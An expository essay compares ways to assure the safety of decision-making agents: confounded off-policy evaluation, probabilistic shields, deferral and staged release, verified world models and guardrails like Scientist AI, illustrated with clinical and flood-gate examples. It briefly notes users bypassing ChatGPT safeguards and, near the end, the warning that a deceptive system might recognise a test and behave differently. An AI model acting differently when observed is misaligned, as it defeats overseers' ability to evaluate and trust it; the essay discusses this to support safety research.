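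Hidden confounding does far more damage when it affects a series of decisions than when it affects only one. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an example in which actions have no effect. Suppose half of patients are robust and will recover, and the other half are frail and won't. Each day, doctors treat two-thirds of the robust patients and one-third of the frail ones. Among patients treated on the first day, 67% recover. Among those treated five days in a row, the robust outnumber the frail by 32 to 1, so 97% recover, compared with 3% of those never treated. With more records, an analyst who can't tell the two groups apart would only become more certain that this useless treatment works.

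Namkoong and colleagues got more useful results by assuming that hidden facts affect only one decision. In their simulation of sepsis, the first decision, whether to give antibiotics, depended on something missing from the records, and the true value of Γ was 5. Their method could show that giving antibiotics was better for values of Γ up to 5.6, whereas a simpler calculation could do so only up to 1.75. (Their Γ compares two patients with the same record, so the clinic's value would be 81 on this scale.) They say that experts, such as the doctors who made the decisions, should help choose a plausible Γ, but if the experts underestimate it, the result will look safer than it is.

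Hess and colleagues go further and train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst confounding that Γ allows. They compared it with standard methods on synthetic data, measuring how much each policy improved on random choices. With weak confounding (Γ = 2), the standard methods improved the outcome by about 1.3 points and the cautious one by 1.12. With stronger confounding (Γ = 6), the standard methods improved it by at most 0.18 and the cautious one by 0.89. The cautious method therefore does worse than the standard ones when the records are nearly complete. It also covers only a single decision, so it does not solve the five-day treatment problem.

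### Shields

A shield is a program that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks those too likely to lead to a safety violation. Most shields need the true probability of each relevant danger, which people seldom know. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ranges estimated from data. Suppose a hospital accepts at most a 1% chance of dangerously low blood sugar, and a large insulin dose caused it in 4 of 1,000 simulated patients. A shield that uses the best estimate, 0.4%, will allow the dose. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.02%, so a shield that assumes the worst value in that range will block the dose.

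They tested both kinds of shield on Pac-Man, another grid game and a media-streaming task. The cautious shields kept the risk within the limit, while those that relied on single estimates often exceeded it unless they had a lot of data. The cautious shields sometimes needed a lot of data too, because with too little the ranges were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The researchers collected up to 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action, which is possible in a simulator but not on a hospital ward.

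Each measurement of safety used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%. The guarantee therefore depends mainly on the researchers' proof, which requires causal knowledge of either which outcomes each action can lead to or the minimum probability of any possible outcome. Without such an assumption, no number of samples can show that an outcome never happens.

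A shield can also learn its model while the agent explores. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a shield allowed about as many safety violations as one with the true model in most of the test environments. But an agent may still break the rules if its shield's model has the wrong structure, according to *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025).

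Building a shield from past records is riskier. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that such a shield will, with high probability, allow only safe actions, but this kind of guarantee is useful only if the records show the actions' true effects. Suppose the clinic forbids any option with a recovery rate below 60%. A shield built from its confounded records would block treatment, even though treatment is the only option whose true recovery rate meets the rule.

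### Deferral and staged release

Some dangers are hard to list in advance, so a program may also need to recognise unfamiliar cases and hand them to a person. Take the program that fails with the 5% of patients its tests left out. Suppose a detector flags 90% of those patients and 2% of the others. Doctors then have to see 6.4% of all patients. If they treat these patients correctly, the overall failure rate drops from 5.1% to about 0.6%.

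However, a detector that responds only to unusual inputs will miss dangerous changes that don't affect the inputs. When bacteria become resistant to a drug, for example, new patients may have the same temperature and blood pressure as earlier ones. Deferring to a person also works only if that person has enough time and information to make the decision. A doctor who sees only the program's summary of a case and has ten seconds to respond is unlikely to catch many of the program's mistakes.

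In a staged release, the hospital starts with a few patients and adds more if the results are good. If the program harms 1% of patients, a first stage of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one harmed patient, and three would be harmed on average. If it harms 0.1%, the chance is only 26%, and the hospital would need about 3,000 patients to reach 95%. A staged release protects patients less when harm is delayed. If outcomes take 90 days to appear and the program treats 50 patients a day, it will have treated 4,500 people before the first results arrive.

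Staff also have to know what else could have changed the results. If the share of severe cases at the clinic rose from 50% to 80%, recovery among treated patients would fall from 70% to 58%, although treatment would still be the better choice. Staff could tell this change in patients apart from a treatment that had stopped working if they recorded severity or kept assigning a few patients at random.

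### Checking actions against a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests are not enough for the most dangerous AI systems, and that their developers should have to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee would have three components. A world model would describe how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification would define which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then prove that the system meets the specification according to the model, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The agent itself could remain a black box, because the verifier could check its individual outputs.

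"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers with a better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The paper ranks world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3.

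Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI that would estimate the harm from another agent's proposed action and block the action if the estimate was too high. It would consider many causal theories instead of relying on the most likely one. Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and gives an action a 0.1% chance of serious harm, while a rival theory has a 10% probability and gives it a 30% chance. The action looks safe under the more likely theory, but the average chance of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, is about 3.1%, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold would block it. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system might never generate the correct theory, and that more research is needed on whether it could guarantee safety.

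The main objection is that nobody has an adequate model of an open setting such as a city or an economy. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that anyone who uses a world model still has to show that it matches reality. One of his examples is a proposal to make DNA-synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans, which would require biological knowledge that nobody has. *AI and World Models* (2026) adds that a model with a veto over harmful outputs would have to forecast human society as well as physical events. Yu (2026) reviews the literature in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to use.

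Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which the verifier then takes into account. This keeps the guarantee from overstating safety but can make it weak. If the model has a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps gives only a 37% guarantee. They add that where human behaviour is too complex to predict, the verifier can check that the system is safe whatever people do, within some set of possibilities. That set has to be chosen with care, because a car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did could never be driven.

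They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This may be true, but the argument doesn't apply to a hospital program, which can kill patients without being able to plan. It also doesn't show that people could read and check the model. Their strongest reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. As with causal graphs, making assumptions explicit makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't guarantee that anyone will find them.

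A cautious guardrail has another problem when doing nothing is also dangerous. In one of the two clinics with identical records described earlier, withholding treatment leads to 15 fewer recoveries per hundred patients, and in the other, giving it leads to 21 fewer. A guardrail that treated both cases as plausible and rejected any action that might do serious harm would reject both options. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which develops the theory of such guardrails, accepts that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis. It says that an agent needs a conservative default action for when its proposal looks too risky. In the clinic example, nobody can tell which option is conservative without a trial or more causal knowledge.

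Society already accepts doctors and drugs on the basis of tests and human oversight, which supports the view that these are enough for an agent too. The strongest argument for this view is that a test uses the real system in the real world, including causes that nobody has thought to model. The trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats revealed a danger in this way that was missing from doctors' causal account. But oversight works only if someone notices a mistake in time to stop it. Relying on tests also means assuming that an agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system might recognise the test.

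### Three decisions

The choice between these views matters least for reversible decisions that an agent makes many times, such as setting the temperature of a cooling plant. Operators can randomly assign each day to the agent or the old controller and compare the energy bills. Supporters of testing should accept the agent if it clearly lowers the bills in every season, its settings have fixed limits, and staff can take over. Supporters of explicit models should ask for little more than a check that the limits are right.

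Trusting a treatment policy learned from records requires much more evidence. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a program that learned insulin doses from the records of 5,228 patients. Its estimated reward was higher than the clinicians' by 1.29 points on a separate set of patients used for internal testing and by 0.39 on an external validation set. Its doses also did well when clinicians reviewed them, but neither the estimated rewards nor the reviews show what would happen to patients who received those doses.

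The hospital could start with a sensitivity analysis. If mild confounding could erase the advantage, it should collect new data before relying on the estimate, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises. Even if the estimate passed this test, both sides should want a randomised trial against doctors, with a shield against dangerous doses. Such trials are feasible. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* reports one with 149 adults, in which a machine-learning system did no worse than senior physicians. According to the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, patients' glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with the system and 73.6% with the physicians. The true difference could be anywhere from 2.7 points in the physicians' favour to 8.0 points in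 the system's.

That trial lasted five days, and even seeing no complications in 75 patients would rule out only those that affect more than about 4% of patients. Supporters of testing should therefore want a staged release after a successful trial. Supporters of explicit models would also want an account of which changes, such as a new drug or sicker patients, should make the hospital stop using the policy. Doctors need that account too, because patients will ask why they got a particular dose.

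The case for an explicit model is much stronger when an action is rare and irreversible. Suppose an agent controls gates that can save a city from a flood by flooding a valley, and the gates need to be opened about once every 30 years. Collecting 3,000 real trials would take 90,000 years. A simulator could produce that many floods in an afternoon, but they would show only how well the agent performs on the simulated river. Even an excellent record on ordinary floods might reveal little about how the agent would handle an extreme one.

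But engineers can test a model of the river against ordinary floods and small releases of water. They don't have to verify everything the agent might do, because it will propose opening the gates so rarely that they can check each proposal against the model. Supporters of explicit models should accept this if the model had predicted past floods well and the proposal held up across the model's range of uncertainty. Supporters of testing would want exercises showing that the operators could understand a proposal and reject it in time. Keeping the gates closed is not a safe default, because the city might flood. But if the engineers open them because the river model shows that they must, they are trusting the model more than the agent.

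The two sides could also agree in advance on a test of their general disagreement. Before a policy is released, the modellers would list the changes they expect to make it fail, and the testers would list the conditions in which they expect it to work. Independent investigators would then test the policy under as many of those changes and conditions as they safely could. If it failed mainly where the modellers had predicted, that would be a reason to demand a model for similar decisions. If it coped with the modellers' changes but failed in ways neither side had foreseen, close monitoring would deserve more effort than modelling.
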